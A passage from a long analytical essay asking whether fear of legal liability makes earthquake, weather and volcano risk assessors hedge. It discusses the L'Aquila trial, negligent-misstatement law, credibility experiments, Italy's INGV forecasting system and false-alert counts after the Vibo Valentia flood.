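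Some vagueness is just habit. Erev and Cohen (1990), cited by Jenkins and colleagues, found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words. Organisations can turn this preference into a rule. Dhami and Mandel report in *Words or numbers?* (2021) that after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq, virtually all the intelligence organisations that introduced policies on stating probability chose standardised verbal terms. An analyst whose reports are secret has little reason to fear a lawsuit from the public, but still writes "likely" because the rules require it.

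### How to tell the causes apart

The table gives an observation that would help to separate each of these causes from legal fear.

| Cause | What to expect if it explains the hedging | What to expect if legal fear explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus rules | Members give more extreme or more exact figures under their own names than in the joint text | Members are at least as guarded alone, when all the blame would fall on one person |
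| Norms of restraint | Scientists also resist dramatic conclusions when nobody could be hurt, as with the dinosaurs | Scientists are guarded only when someone could be hurt and take them to court |
| No reliable model | Scientists publish a number once they have a method, even though the law is the same | Scientists have a method and a number but keep the number internal |
| Political negotiation | The scientists' draft is more explicit than the version officials approve | The scientists' first draft is already guarded |
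| Fear for reputation | Scientists with legal immunity stay guarded in public but are explicit when anonymous | Legal immunity is enough to make them explicit |

These comparisons work best when only one cause is present, which is rare. The climate scientists who left out the ice-sheet estimate lacked a reliable model and also had to agree on a text. Brysse and colleagues write that scientists can be brave about resisting outside pressure, but that political attacks on climate scientists encouraged the restraint they already preferred. Legal fear could work in the same way, by giving a cautious person one more reason to be cautious. It might then affect wording, but removing it would leave the other causes in place.

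### Whether clearer statements would have been a better defence at L'Aquila

The L'Aquila trial is evidence against the other assumption, that vagueness protects an assessor in court. On the day of the verdict, David Ropeik, a Harvard Extension School instructor who had written a book on risk perception, argued in Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict* that the trial had never been about science. He noted that prosecutors had accused the defendants of giving "inexact, incomplete and contradictory" information. Vincenzo Vittorini, who lost his wife and daughter in the earthquake and led a group that pressed for the trial, agreed that nobody could have predicted it. "All we wanted was clearer information on risks in order to make our choices," he said.

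Ropeik's main complaint was that the scientists left town and let an official who was not a seismologist speak for them. He thought they would certainly have been more careful and added more qualifications. He also blamed the government for making nobody on the Major Risks Commission responsible for explaining its conclusions to the public. But he did not think that poor communication had directly caused the deaths or justified manslaughter convictions. Ropeik got some of the facts wrong. Barberi did speak cautiously on local television, and De Bernardinis gave his "no danger" interview before the meeting, so he could not have been describing what the scientists said there.

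Steven Shore, a physicist at the University of Pisa, went further in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (2012). He wrote that the scientists were the only people able to check what the public was being told and should have corrected it immediately. He complained that the minutes contained "nothing specific, quantitative, or precise". In his view, nobody could honestly have told residents that there was nothing to worry about, but the evidence did support telling them that conditions might be changing and that they should take more care. He thought the scientists would have lost little credibility if they had given this warning and no earthquake had followed. He gave the example of Hawaii, where people routinely receive tsunami warnings and respond properly.

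The reaction to NASA's ozone warning suggests that Shore was too optimistic about the consequences of false alarms. Neither writer knew that the appeal judges would acquit the six scientists for reasons other than the vague wording of their minutes.

A clear statement would also have needed the right content. Shore noted that many press reports put the chance of the earthquake at less than 0.001 per cent, or 1 in 100,000. If the commission had published only that figure, it might have reassured some residents as much as De Bernardinis's interview did, and prosecutors could still have asked whether it kept them indoors. A statement would have been much easier to defend if it had also said how far the swarm had raised the usual risk, how uncertain the estimate was, and that people in weak houses should still go outside after a strong shock. Ropeik and Shore make a good case for a fuller statement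 like this, but not for publishing the number alone.

### When a risk statement can lead to liability

In England and other common-law countries, where much of the law comes from judges' decisions, people can sue for negligent misstatement, meaning a careless statement that caused them loss. Broadly, they have to show that the speaker owed them a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered loss as a result.

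Suppose a tour company pays a volcanologist to say whether a crater will be safe to visit next month. She knows who will use her answer and why, so she probably owes the company a duty of care. A stranger who hears her on the radio would usually find it harder to show that she had taken on responsibility for his decisions. If she puts the chance of an eruption at 1 in 500 and the volcano erupts, that doesn't prove she was careless, because 1-in-500 events sometimes happen. A court would want to know how she reached the figure, and she could answer by producing her data and calculations.

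Now suppose she has worked out the same figure but tells the company only that "volcanoes are always unpredictable". This might help her if the company claims it relied on her advice, since it would struggle to show that such a vague statement persuaded it to go ahead. But it makes it harder for her to argue that she took reasonable care, because the company paid for an assessment and she withheld the useful part. If she owed no duty to anyone, she would be safer saying nothing, since common-law courts don't generally hold people liable for failing to volunteer information. Vagueness therefore gives her some protection, but probably less than good records or, where she has the choice, silence.

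Public bodies elsewhere may have less room to be vague. *Implications of legal scrutiny processes* (Bretton, Gottsmann and colleagues, 2015) reviews several court cases on natural hazards. In one, from Chile, Mario Segundo Ovando Garcés stayed at home after an earthquake because he had heard the regional governor on the radio dismissing the risk of a tsunami. A tsunami killed him 20 minutes later. The navy's oceanographic service admitted making errors and giving officials unclear information, and in 2013 Chile's Supreme Court held government agencies responsible for his death.

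The European Court of Human Rights has also ruled that states must give people access to essential information about risks to their health and safety, and in some circumstances may have to provide it without being asked. A government that had a usable estimate of a serious danger might therefore breach its obligations by publishing only general remarks. However, these duties fall on states, so an individual scientist would not answer to that court.

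Bretton and colleagues reasoned that the trial judge in the L'Aquila case must have found a legal duty to give the public information that was "complete", "precise" and "clear". Being vague would breach that duty. The appeal judges considered the law on the commission's duties too loosely worded to create such a duty, and said that the experts should have been judged on how well they followed the science of the time. An assessor can meet that test by giving a number if the science supports one, or by explaining why it doesn't.

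Assessors who worry about blame can also protect themselves in other ways. The scientific committee that advised on the volcano in Montserrat put a disclaimer in its reports stating that the government was responsible for its own decisions. Bretton and colleagues cite research suggesting that these reports clearly showed the scientists' anxiety about liability, particularly from 2002 onwards. Such a disclaimer moves responsibility for the decision onto the government without making the risk estimate less exact.

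### Credibility after an unlikely event

A speaker may care more about losing credibility than about losing a court case. Jenkins and colleagues' first experiment, with the invented volcano, suggested that saying "20% likelihood" damages credibility less than saying "unlikely" when the event happens. In their second experiment, 243 people read about either a forest fire or a flood. A geologist described the chance of it spreading a certain distance as "unlikely", "20%" or "10–30%", and it then spread that far. The geologist again lost the most credibility after saying "unlikely". In a third experiment, with 246 people, the loss of credibility did not differ significantly between "20%", "10–30%" and "15–25%".

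Participants seem to have thought worse of the geologist who said "unlikely", but the wording did not clearly change what they chose to do. It had no significant effect on whether they would evacuate the city in the volcano experiment, and it did not affect how much they would pay for home insurance in the second experiment. In an earlier volcano study by Doyle and colleagues, which Jenkins and colleagues discuss, more people recommended evacuation when they read a numerical range than when they read a verbal phrase. However, those ranges described much higher probabilities, such as 73–83%.

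Jenkins and colleagues think "unlikely" harms an assessor's credibility because it directs attention to the event not happening, so people are more surprised when it does. They predicted that a phrase such as "there is a chance" would do about as well as a number, but they did not test this. If they are right, an assessor who says she can never exclude a large earthquake may lose no more credibility than one who gives a figure.

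Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found the same credibility advantage for numbers when a low-probability event happened. But when it did not happen, the forecaster gained more credibility from using words. For high-probability events, the format made no difference.

This gives an assessor a non-legal reason to prefer words to numbers. If she issues 20 forecasts of separate events that each have a 5% chance, about 19 of the events will not happen. She would do better with words on those 19 occasions and with a number on the remaining one. Whether words are better overall depends on how much credibility she gains or loses each time. "Unlikely" may well serve her for years. But prosecutors and grieving families will examine the one forecast that came before a disaster, and a number would have served her better there.

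Collins and Mandel also found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the recommendation. A resident who hears that a large earthquake is "unlikely" may take this as advice to stay at home, even if the seismologist only meant to describe the odds. The courts in the L'Aquila case had to decide whether reassuring words had kept people indoors, so a speaker who wants to avoid that accusation has good reason to state the odds and the advice separately.

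Listeners are also more likely to understand a number as the speaker intended. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared words, numbers and the two together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Participants' interpretations matched the official meaning better when they saw a number, with or without words. An organisation that wants to keep its usual phrases could therefore make them clearer by adding numbers, although the volcano experiment suggests that its speakers would keep more credibility by using numbers alone.

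### Written standards that could stand up in court

Assessors might be less tempted to protect themselves with vague wording if they knew in advance what a court would expect of them. Bretton and colleagues argued in 2015 that volcanologists did not know this. One of those colleagues, Willy Aspinall, had been urging scientists to check their legal position since 2011. The group wrote that a lawyer can tell a volcanologist she has a duty to inform the authorities but can say little about what she must do to fulfil it. They called this lack of recognised standards "standard equivocality". Most countries do not even have rules about who may call themselves a geologist. Without such standards, a court has to work out after a disaster what the scientist should have done, as the L'Aquila trial judge had to.

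In their 2018 paper, Bretton and colleagues proposed written standards for hazard assessments that would be "robust enough to bear legal scrutiny", along with a draft code of practice. There are four standards:

- **Materiality:** the assessment should answer what its users need to know, including how fast and how precisely they need to know it.
- **Proximity:** users should be able to get the advice at the right time and place.
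- **Comprehensibility:** users should be able to work out what the advice means without difficulty.
- **Integrity:** the scientists should build the kind of relationship with users that makes them willing to trust the advice and act on it.

An assessor who followed such a code could show a court that she had done what her profession considered reasonable, whether or not the disaster happened. A deliberately empty statement would fail the code's requirement of comprehensibility, and usually that of materiality. The code would therefore give her a reason to be clear, while simple immunity would protect her whatever she said.

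Bretton and colleagues surveyed 33 volcanologists, and interviewed 18 of them at length, to find out whether they would accept such standards. The sample included many leading figures in the field, but it was small, and the researchers acknowledged that it might lean towards Britain and the United States. They did not survey the officials who use the assessments, although the standards are mainly meant to serve them.

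A code could also backfire. Prosecutors could quote it against a scientist who skipped a step during an emergency, and organisations might follow it mainly to avoid blame. Bretton and colleagues themselves list "playing it by the book" as a known strategy for doing so. But if the code required a probability, or an explanation of why the assessor could not give one, following it to the letter would still produce useful information.

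### When assessors misjudge the law

Even if vagueness protects assessors poorly, they may not know this. A seismologist words a bulletin according to what she thinks a court would do, and she may have learned about L'Aquila from a headline saying that scientists went to prison for failing to predict an earthquake. Legal fear could therefore explain vagueness even if vagueness offers little protection. People often take precautions that don't work, and an assessor could be vague for years without finding out whether it would have helped her in court.

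Bretton and colleagues assumed that many scientists believe their legal risks are growing, but did not measure it. The belief would be understandable, because with few prosecutions to learn from and no agreed standards, even a well-informed scientist would have trouble predicting how a court would rule. Her institute's lawyer may not correct her either, because the lawyer has to worry about sentences that someone could quote against the institute later, and has much less reason to worry about residents who were never told the odds.

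But if assessors are vague mainly because they misjudge their legal risk, accurate information should make them less so. Those who know how the L'Aquila appeals ended should be more explicit than colleagues with the same legal exposure who remember only the convictions, and good legal training should make a difference even where the law stays the same. If well-informed assessors are just as vague as the others, either they consider the remaining legal risk too high or they are hedging for reasons unrelated to the law. Asking them what they think a court would do, and comparing their answers with what they publish, would help to show which.

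## Italian earthquake forecasting before and after the 2012 verdict

On 1 January 2013, ten weeks after the L'Aquila verdict, a computer at Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV) began calculating earthquake probabilities for most of the country in real time. Seismologists call this operational earthquake forecasting, the regular production of short-term earthquake probabilities for authorities or the public. In Italy, only the authorities have received them. The system matters for the argument about liability because it records what seismologists had reason to believe in any given week, which someone could compare with what officials told residents. It also complicates the argument because the plan for it dates from 2009, long before the convictions.

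### What the international commission recommended

Two weeks after the earthquake, the Italian government authorised an international panel to report on earthquake forecasting and how civil protection could use it. Bertolaso appointed ten geoscientists from nine countries. Thomas Jordan, director of the Southern California Earthquake Center, chaired the panel, and its members included Warner Marzocchi, INGV's chief scientist, who later helped build Italy's forecasting system. The panel asked Barberi and Boschi, whom the court convicted in 2012, for advice on forecasting procedures.

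This panel, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, published its recommendations on 2 October 2009 in a summary called *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009). The commission's full report of the same name (2011) repeated them and added the research behind them. The recommendations predate the verdict by three years and were not a response to the prosecution.

The summary distinguishes a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place, period and range of magnitudes, from a forecast, which gives the probability that it will. The panel found no reliable way to predict large earthquakes over days or weeks, so it advised Italy to develop forecasts. The probabilities in these forecasts are nearly always low. A burst of small shocks can make a large earthquake many times more likely and still leave its probability below 1% a day.

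Even so, the panel recommended that the Civil Protection Department continuously inform the public about earthquake probabilities, even in quiet periods. Residents would then get used to seeing the risk vary. The panel also expected good official information to weaken unfounded claims, which was a reasonable hope after Giuliani's radon warnings.

Two of its recommendations would help to keep scientists apart from the people who make decisions, though it did not explicitly propose that separation. An independent panel of experts would interpret the forecasts and report directly to the head of the department. The department would decide in advance what to do if the probability passed a threshold, and would justify each step with an analysis of costs and benefits.

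Suppose that opening shelters in a town for a week costs €200,000 and would prevent €50 million in losses if a large earthquake struck. The shelters are worth opening when the chance of the earthquake is above 200,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.004, or 1 in 250. With this threshold, officials supply the two sums of money and the seismologist supplies the probability, so nobody has to ask her whether it is safe to stay at home. In Science News' *Italian earthquake verdict exposes rifts between science and society*, Jordan said the convicted scientists "got snookered" into answering a yes-or-no question about whether a large earthquake was coming.

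The 2009 summary does not mention legal liability. In the preface to the 2011 report, Jordan explained governments' caution without referring to the courts. He wrote that short-term probabilities of large earthquakes are never high, and that nobody had convincingly shown how much they add to ordinary long-term hazard maps.

The full report also states that Italy had not yet established any operational procedures for short-term forecasting, so there was little for the verdict to curtail. During the swarm of early 2009, representatives of INGV and the Civil Protection Department said that nobody had a validated method of prediction, that swarms were common in the area, and that the probability of a much larger earthquake remained small. They gave no figures, and this was before anyone had prosecuted an Italian seismologist over L'Aquila. INGV did begin producing 24-hour aftershock forecasts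 on the morning of 7 April 2009, the day after the main earthquake, but as a scientific test.

### How the Italian system turns small shocks into probabilities

Marzocchi, Lombardi and Casarotti, all at INGV, described the system to other seismologists in the journal article *The establishment of an operational earthquake forecasting system in Italy* (2014). *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, by Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023), most of whom also work at INGV, explains more fully how the system works and how well it has done. The system divides Italy into 8,993 cells, each about 8 by 11 kilometres. It leaves out Sardinia, which has too few earthquakes to calibrate the models, and the area around Etna, where magma causes many of the shocks. Every midnight, and again after any shock of magnitude 3.5 or more, it calculates the chance of an earthquake in each cell over the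 next seven days. Users can choose a threshold of magnitude 4 or 5.5, or a given strength of shaking.

The forecast combines three statistical models, which rely on the tendency of earthquakes to trigger others nearby. One regularity they use is the Omori–Utsu law, which describes how aftershocks become less frequent with time:

*N*(*t*) = *k* / (*t* + *c*)<sup>*p*</sup>

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of aftershocks per day at time *t* after a shock, and *k* is larger for shocks that trigger more aftershocks. The exponent *p* is usually close to 1, so the rate roughly halves whenever the elapsed time doubles. The constant *c* is no more than a few minutes and keeps the rate finite at the start. The other regularity is the Gutenberg–Richter relationship: earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude.

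Suppose, with invented but realistic figures, that a magnitude 4.1 shock struck a town yesterday and that *k* = 2 for aftershocks of magnitude 2 or more. With *p* = 1 and *c* small enough to ignore, the rate is now 2 a day and will fall to 1 a day tomorrow. The expected number over the coming week, from day 1 to day 8 after the shock, is 2 × ln(8 ÷ 1), or about 4.2. One in a hundred of these should reach magnitude 4, which is two units higher, so the expected number that large is 0.042 and the chance of at least one is about 4%. About one in 3,200 should reach magnitude 5.5, so the chance of an earthquake that large is about 0.13%, or 1 in 760.

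A real forecast adds up the contributions of all recent shocks, so a swarm gives a higher figure than its largest shock would alone. Two of the three models also include aftershocks triggered by earlier aftershocks. The system then takes a weighted average of the models' forecasts.

Even 4% is high by the standards of these forecasts. Between January 2013 and May 2020, 172 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more struck inside the grid, or about one every 20,000 weeks in an average cell. If all the aftershocks in the example fell in one cell, its chance of such an earthquake would be about 800 times the average. An earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more would still almost certainly not happen that week. A mayor who received these numbers would have to decide whether to worry about the increase or take comfort in the low odds, which is why the international commission wanted thresholds agreed in advance.

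The forecasts are useful but imperfect. When Spassiani and colleagues compared them with 10,000 simulated histories, they found that earthquakes had occurred in more cells and weeks than the forecasts implied. They attributed this mainly to the hours after a very strong shock, when seismic networks miss many of the smaller ones and the models have too little data. The discrepancy shrank considerably when they left out one day after each of the six strongest shocks. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, tested the same three models and two ways of combining them, and reported a "substantial lack of calibration" in various models. A calibrated model's 1% forecasts come true about 1% of the time. The combination that INGV uses also scored slightly worse than the best of its three components. A careful seismologist might therefore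 want to withhold a figure from the public for a while, even with no fear of legal action.

### Who sees the numbers

Since 2015, INGV has reported the forecasts to the Major Risks Commission every four months, daily during important earthquake sequences, and whenever the commission asks for them. Spassiani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the system was still not open to the public, although people were discussing whether and how to open it. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, a 2024 review by Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, including several of the Italian forecasters, reported that regional governments had recently received the forecasts too, to start a discussion about how to use and communicate them. Otherwise only authorised personnel had access. That review is the latest account to hand, and the arrangements may have changed by 2026.

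The operators' reason for this is the best evidence in Italy that liability affects what the public hears. Spassiani and colleagues produce the forecasts every night and know the models' weaknesses well, but the first obstacle they mention is the law. They describe the legal system as "unclear on roles and responsibilities" of the scientists who deliver the information, call this a major obstacle, and say it has easily predictable consequences after the L'Aquila trial. They were writing more than seven years after the acquittals became final.

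This is only a short remark in a technical paper, though, and it does not describe a lawyer preventing anyone from publishing a forecast. The operators also have other worries. In a talk about the earthquakes that hit central Italy in 2016 and 2017, *Progresses and challenges for Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, Marzocchi (2017) said that the system had produced reliable forecasts of the largest shocks. The difficulties he listed included how useful the information is and how to communicate a small chance of a disaster.

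INGV calculates explicit earthquake probabilities and gives them to officials but not to the public. If fear of liability is the reason, it has led INGV to withhold its estimates from the public rather than make them vague. Uncertainty about how to explain a probability such as 1 in 760 to frightened people could also be the reason.

The 2014 appeal ruling rejected a shared duty to inform the public, which may have made the arrangement more attractive. Although the ruling was good news for scientists, an Italian seismologist could reasonably conclude that advising officials is safer than addressing residents. Seismologists would also have reason to distrust the press. According to *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* (2017), at least two television stations and a newspaper reported De Bernardinis's "no danger" interview the next morning as if the scientists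 had made the announcement.

Other Italian rulings may worry forecasters more. *Between Necessity and Legal Responsibility* (2021), a study by legal scholars and INGV researchers, describes two manslaughter cases against mayors. In 2010 the Court of Cassation annulled the acquittal of the mayor of Sarno, where a mudslide had killed residents. The court held that people must take the greatest care when they do not understand a natural phenomenon well, because they cannot rule out the most destructive outcome. In 2018 it convicted two mayors after a falling rock killed two students, and said that anyone judging what is foreseeable must imagine events worse than those of the past. The study concludes that this reasoning makes everything foreseeable.

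A judge who reasoned in this way might treat a published figure of 1 in 760 as proof that the forecaster had foreseen the earthquake, so the low probability would be little protection for her. But the people on trial were mayors, who could order an evacuation. A seismologist who reports a probability and leaves the decision to someone else is in a different position if the law clearly separates the two roles, but the operators complain that it doesn't. The study is also about a different technology, early warning systems that detect an earthquake already under way.

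Marzocchi, at least, did not respond to the verdict by becoming vaguer. A few months later, in *New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial*, Marzocchi (2013) presented operational forecasting as a way for seismologists to protect people better and "(possibly)" avoid accusations like those in the trial. He evidently thought that regular, tested probabilities would be easier to defend than the remarks made at the meeting of 31 March 2009.

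Italian seismologists also kept publishing numerical forecasts in journals. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reproduced a map from the 2014 article showing the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or more anywhere in Italy during the week beginning 31 December 2013. The article appeared in September 2014, when the six scientists were still waiting for their appeal. By then the map was eight months old and could not affect whether residents stayed indoors, so its publication is weak evidence of whether the seismologists would have shown it to residents at the time.

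### Resignations, an alert and a warning

People also cite three episodes as effects of the trial: resignations from the Major Risks Commission in 2012, an earthquake alert in the Tuscan district of Garfagnana in January 2013, and the commission's statement in January 2017 that further large shocks were possible. None of them alone shows that scientists became vague.

Someone who resigns from an advisory body stops giving advice, so the resignations count as silence. Scientists may resign because they fear prosecution, but they may also resign to protest a verdict they consider unjust, and those protesting might be willing to speak plainly elsewhere. If the most anxious members leave, the remaining ones may word their statements as boldly as before, and comparing the wording before and after the verdict would miss its effect.

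The Garfagnana alert looks like over-warning, partly because it came three months after the convictions, when anyone advising the Civil Protection Department knew that a court had just punished experts for reassuring the public. But it may have been a reasonable precaution at low odds, like opening the shelters in the earlier example. Whether an earthquake followed can't show which it was, because most justified alerts at such odds are followed by no earthquake.

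Stored forecasts may show what the scientists had reason to believe. The INGV system had started running in real time that month, and it stores the rates each model produces at each run. Anyone with access could look up the rates for Garfagnana on the day of the alert. If they were close to normal, the alert was hard to justify on seismological grounds, and fear of blame becomes a plausible explanation. If they had risen a hundredfold, the alert may have been a cautious response to the forecast.

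The January 2017 statement followed one of Italy's strongest earthquake sequences in decades. A magnitude 6.0 shock struck near Amatrice on 24 August 2016 and a magnitude 6.5 shock near Norcia on 30 October, and four more shocks exceeded magnitude 5 on 18 January. Saying then that further large shocks were possible was not in itself an exaggeration. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a finding that between 1980 and 2019 more than 10% of the world's earthquakes of magnitude 6 or above were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 kilometres.

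Saying only that more large shocks were possible would be true but could still be vague. By then INGV was sending the commission daily reports during important sequences, so its members should have had probabilities. If they knew the chance was, say, 1 in 200 for the week and told residents only that a large shock could happen, they withheld the most informative part. They may have done so to protect themselves from liability, or because they believed residents could not make sense of 1 in 200.

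### Public forecasts elsewhere

In March 2009, one week before the L'Aquila meeting, Californian scientists responded to a similar swarm by publishing the probability of a major earthquake. More than fifty small earthquakes had struck near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault, which had not ruptured there since about 1680. The largest, on 24 March, had a magnitude of 4.8. Three and a half hours after it, the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the state, met by telephone. The council reported that the swarm might have raised the probability of a major earthquake on the fault to between 1 and 5 per cent over the next several days. The normal chance was about 0.003 per cent a day, so the risk was some 100 to 500 times higher than usual by this estimate. No major earthquake followed.

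Science News pointed out that members of the council have statutory immunity from prosecution, which the Italian scientists lacked. The Californians also had a written protocol, adopted in 1991, that sorts the chance of a major earthquake over three days into four levels: 0.1–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Anyone following it has to give a number, and "1 to 5 percent" is the second-lowest level. The Major Risks Commission had no such protocol. With immunity alone, the Californians might have called a large earthquake unlikely, and an Italian panel using the protocol might have given a number even without immunity.

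The Californians were also less open than this suggests. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, the council's statement took a full day to reach the state's emergency offices in southern California. Members used it to answer questions about the swarm, but the state issued no formal public advisory. It had issued one in 2001 after a smaller earthquake in the same place. The advisers' immunity did not make officials more consistent about issuing advisories.

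Much of the earthquake forecasting Americans now see depends less on scientists' judgement. The US Geological Survey has published aftershock forecasts for California since 1989 and for the whole country since 2018. By 2011, a seismic network in California was automatically posting the chance of another strong shock after every earthquake above magnitude 5. A programmed bulletin uses the same wording each time, so a scientist afraid of liability would have to change the program to make it vaguer. Automation could therefore keep probabilities explicit without any change in the law, as long as no one switches it off.

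New Zealand has had public earthquake forecasts since a magnitude 7.1 earthquake at Darfield in 2010, and researchers there have worked extensively with users to test how to present them. Several of the country's forecasters work at GNS Science, which was facing charges in 2021 over the Whakaari eruption. Mizrahi and colleagues still described New Zealand's forecasts as public in 2024, so the prosecution evidently did not stop the institute's scientists from publishing explicit probabilities about a different hazard. It could have made the accompanying text more cautious, but we would have to compare the forecasts themselves to find out.

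Japan stopped issuing one kind of earthquake forecast for a scientific reason. From 1998, the Japan Meteorological Agency published the probability of strong aftershocks over periods of a few days, doing so after 15 earthquakes. Its method assumed that the first large shock would be the largest. In April 2016, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto, and a magnitude 7.3 earthquake followed 28 hours later. The agency then stopped giving aftershock probabilities for the first week after a large earthquake, because the Kumamoto earthquakes had shown that its method was invalid. If the same thing had happened in Italy in 2016, commentators would very likely have blamed the L'Aquila trial.

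These countries differ in their geological faults, institutions and experience of disasters as well as their laws, so it is hard to learn much about liability by comparing them. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Italy may be the only country with a complete operational system as the international commission defined it, because it produces forecasts for the whole country all the time, whereas New Zealand and the United States produce them for particular earthquake sequences. But the commission's definition also included official dissemination of forecasts to help communities prepare, which Italian residents do not get.

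Most countries with dangerous earthquakes have no operational forecasting system. In Eos' *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Leila Mizrahi of the Swiss Seismological Service listed insufficient data, gaps in knowledge, limited resources and a lack of guidance as possible reasons, but did not mention liability. Her review also describes an exercise in which 20 forecasting experts answered two surveys and took part in an online workshop. They agreed that forecasters should design their communications with the people who will use them, but they were reluctant to endorse particular models or tests. The group was not representative, and the exercise covered only developing models, testing them and communicating the results, so it provides little evidence of how many forecasters would be more explicit if they did not fear being taken to court.

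### What the timing can show

The main dates only partly fit the idea that Italian scientists said less after the convictions and more after the acquittals.

| Date | Forecasting in Italy | The six scientists |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | INGV begins daily aftershock forecasts as a scientific test | Not yet on trial |
| October 2009 | The international commission recommends continuous public probabilities | Not yet on trial |
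| January 2013 | INGV's system starts running in real time | Appealing against six-year sentences |
| 2015 | The Major Risks Commission begins to receive regular reports | Acquitted on appeal the previous November; acquittals final in November 2015 |
| 2023 | The public still has no access | Cleared for more than seven years |
| 2024 | Regional governments have recently received forecasts | Cleared for more than eight years |

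The regular reports began soon after the first acquittals, as the argument about fear would predict. But the system was still being tested in 2014, and designers usually give officials a new service once they trust it. The launch in January 2013 doesn't fit well with a general fear of liability, because INGV scientists began running a system that produces explicit probabilities while colleagues faced prison. And if the convictions had kept those probabilities from the public, the acquittals should have helped to release them, yet the system was still closed eight years later. Spassiani and colleagues would answer that the acquittals did not clarify who is responsible for what. That is reasonable, but it means the obstacle is the state of Italian law in general, not the 2012 verdict.

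The earthquake would probably have changed Italian forecasting even without a trial, since the government asked foreign experts for advice within weeks. Reforms prompted by the earthquake could explain any improvement after 2012, and they could also have hidden some damage done by the verdict. Without the verdict, the public might have had the forecasts by 2015. California, New Zealand and Japan differ too much from Italy to show what would have happened without a trial.

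Italian authorities did not issue short-term probabilities before 2009, so there is no series of numerical bulletins that could have become vague in 2012. A researcher could at most look for a change in verbal statements, from something like a calibrated hedge to something emptier, which is a matter of judgement. This would require collecting the public statements that INGV, the Civil Protection Department and the Major Risks Commission made during earthquake sequences from before 2009 until well after 2015. People who did not know the dates would then classify each statement as numerical, vague or over-warning.

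From 2013 onwards, the researcher could also compare each statement with the probability the system had calculated for that area and week. If officials used the same reassuring or empty phrases whether the probability was 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500, residents were not getting information the state already had. To blame liability, the researcher would also have to show that this gap between forecasts and statements changed with the rulings, or was smaller among officials with less legal responsibility. The published tests of the Italian system compare its forecasts with earthquakes and do not examine what officials said about the forecasts.

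## Weather, tsunami and volcano warnings under threat of prosecution

Weather alerts are easier to study than Italian earthquake statements, because anyone can count the alerts and compare the total with the number of heavy storms. Finding out whether the earthquake statements became vaguer would require judging the wording of each one. A group of Italian researchers counted weather alerts after a 2006 flood led to criminal charges, compared them with heavy storms, and concluded that fear of prosecution had made officials issue more false alerts. If they were right, the prosecution led to over-warning rather than vagueness. Their figures give this conclusion some support, but less than they claimed.

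### The Vibo Valentia flood and Italy's weather alerts

In the summer of 2006, more than 200 millimetres of rain fell in about three hours on Vibo Valentia, a town in southern Italy, and four people died. Prosecutors charged ten people, including a director in the national Civil Protection Department, whom they accused of failing to issue an alert although the storm's severity was "predictable and expected". Experts then showed that the weather models had not forecast the storm correctly and radar and satellite data had arrived too late to correct the forecast. A judge dismissed the charges in September 2009 after a preliminary inquiry.

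Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues (2011), in *The legal status of Uncertainty*, used the case to argue that criminal law was distorting Italy's weather alerts. Since September 2005, each Italian region has been able to issue its own alerts, with three levels for rain so heavy that it falls on average once every 2, 5 or 20 years. Officials don't have to issue an alert when a forecast passes one of these thresholds, because experts first consider whether the rain would be dangerous in that area. Altamura and colleagues believed that officials had largely given up this discretion so that they could prove their diligence if they ended up in court. But they did not test this directly by counting how often forecasts had passed a threshold without officials issuing an alert.

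They counted alerts and "events". An event meant that at least one rain gauge in Italy had recorded rain falling at 50 millimetres an hour. They calculated the share of false alerts as one minus the ratio of events to alerts, which for 2006 gives 1 − 34 ÷ 54, or 37%. In the table below, the surplus is alerts minus events, and the last column shows what the false-alert share would have been if the surplus had stayed at 20 every year.

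| Year | Alerts | Events | Surplus | False-alert share | Share with a constant surplus of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 20 | 37% | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 40 | 82% | 69% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 56 | 70% | 45% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 85 | 65% | 30% |

The false-alert share was highest in 2007, the year after the flood, and Altamura and colleagues saw this as the first effect of defensive behaviour. But officials issued fewer alerts that year than in 2006, and there were only nine events. As the last column shows, so little heavy rain fell that the share would have jumped to 69% even if officials had issued no more surplus alerts than before. The figures for 2008 and 2009 support their argument better, although the false-alert share fell in both years. By 2009 the surplus was more than four times as large as in 2006, while the number of events had risen by only about a third.

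### Problems with the false-alert figures

The formula is seriously flawed because it subtracts all the events from all the alerts, which assumes that officials issued an alert for every event. If the Vibo Valentia storm counts as one of the 34 events in 2006, it cancels out a false alert elsewhere in the country, even though the case arose because nobody had issued an alert for the storm.

The effect could be large. Altamura and colleagues cite research in which weather models correctly forecast 90% of ordinary events but only 35% of extreme ones. Suppose officials issued alerts for only 35% of the events in each year. About 12 alerts would then have been correct in 2006 and about 16 in 2009. The share of false alerts would have risen from 78% to 88%, or ten percentage points instead of 28. The number of false alerts would still have risen from about 42 to about 115. We can therefore be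 fairly confident that Italians received more false alerts in 2009 than in 2006, but much less confident that each alert had become less reliable.

The definition of an event creates other errors. Steady rain can be dangerous without reaching 50 millimetres an hour, so a justified alert for it might count as false. At Sarno in 1998, about 16 hours of rain triggered more than a hundred landslides. Several regions might also issue alerts for one large storm, and Altamura and colleagues do not explain how they counted such alerts.

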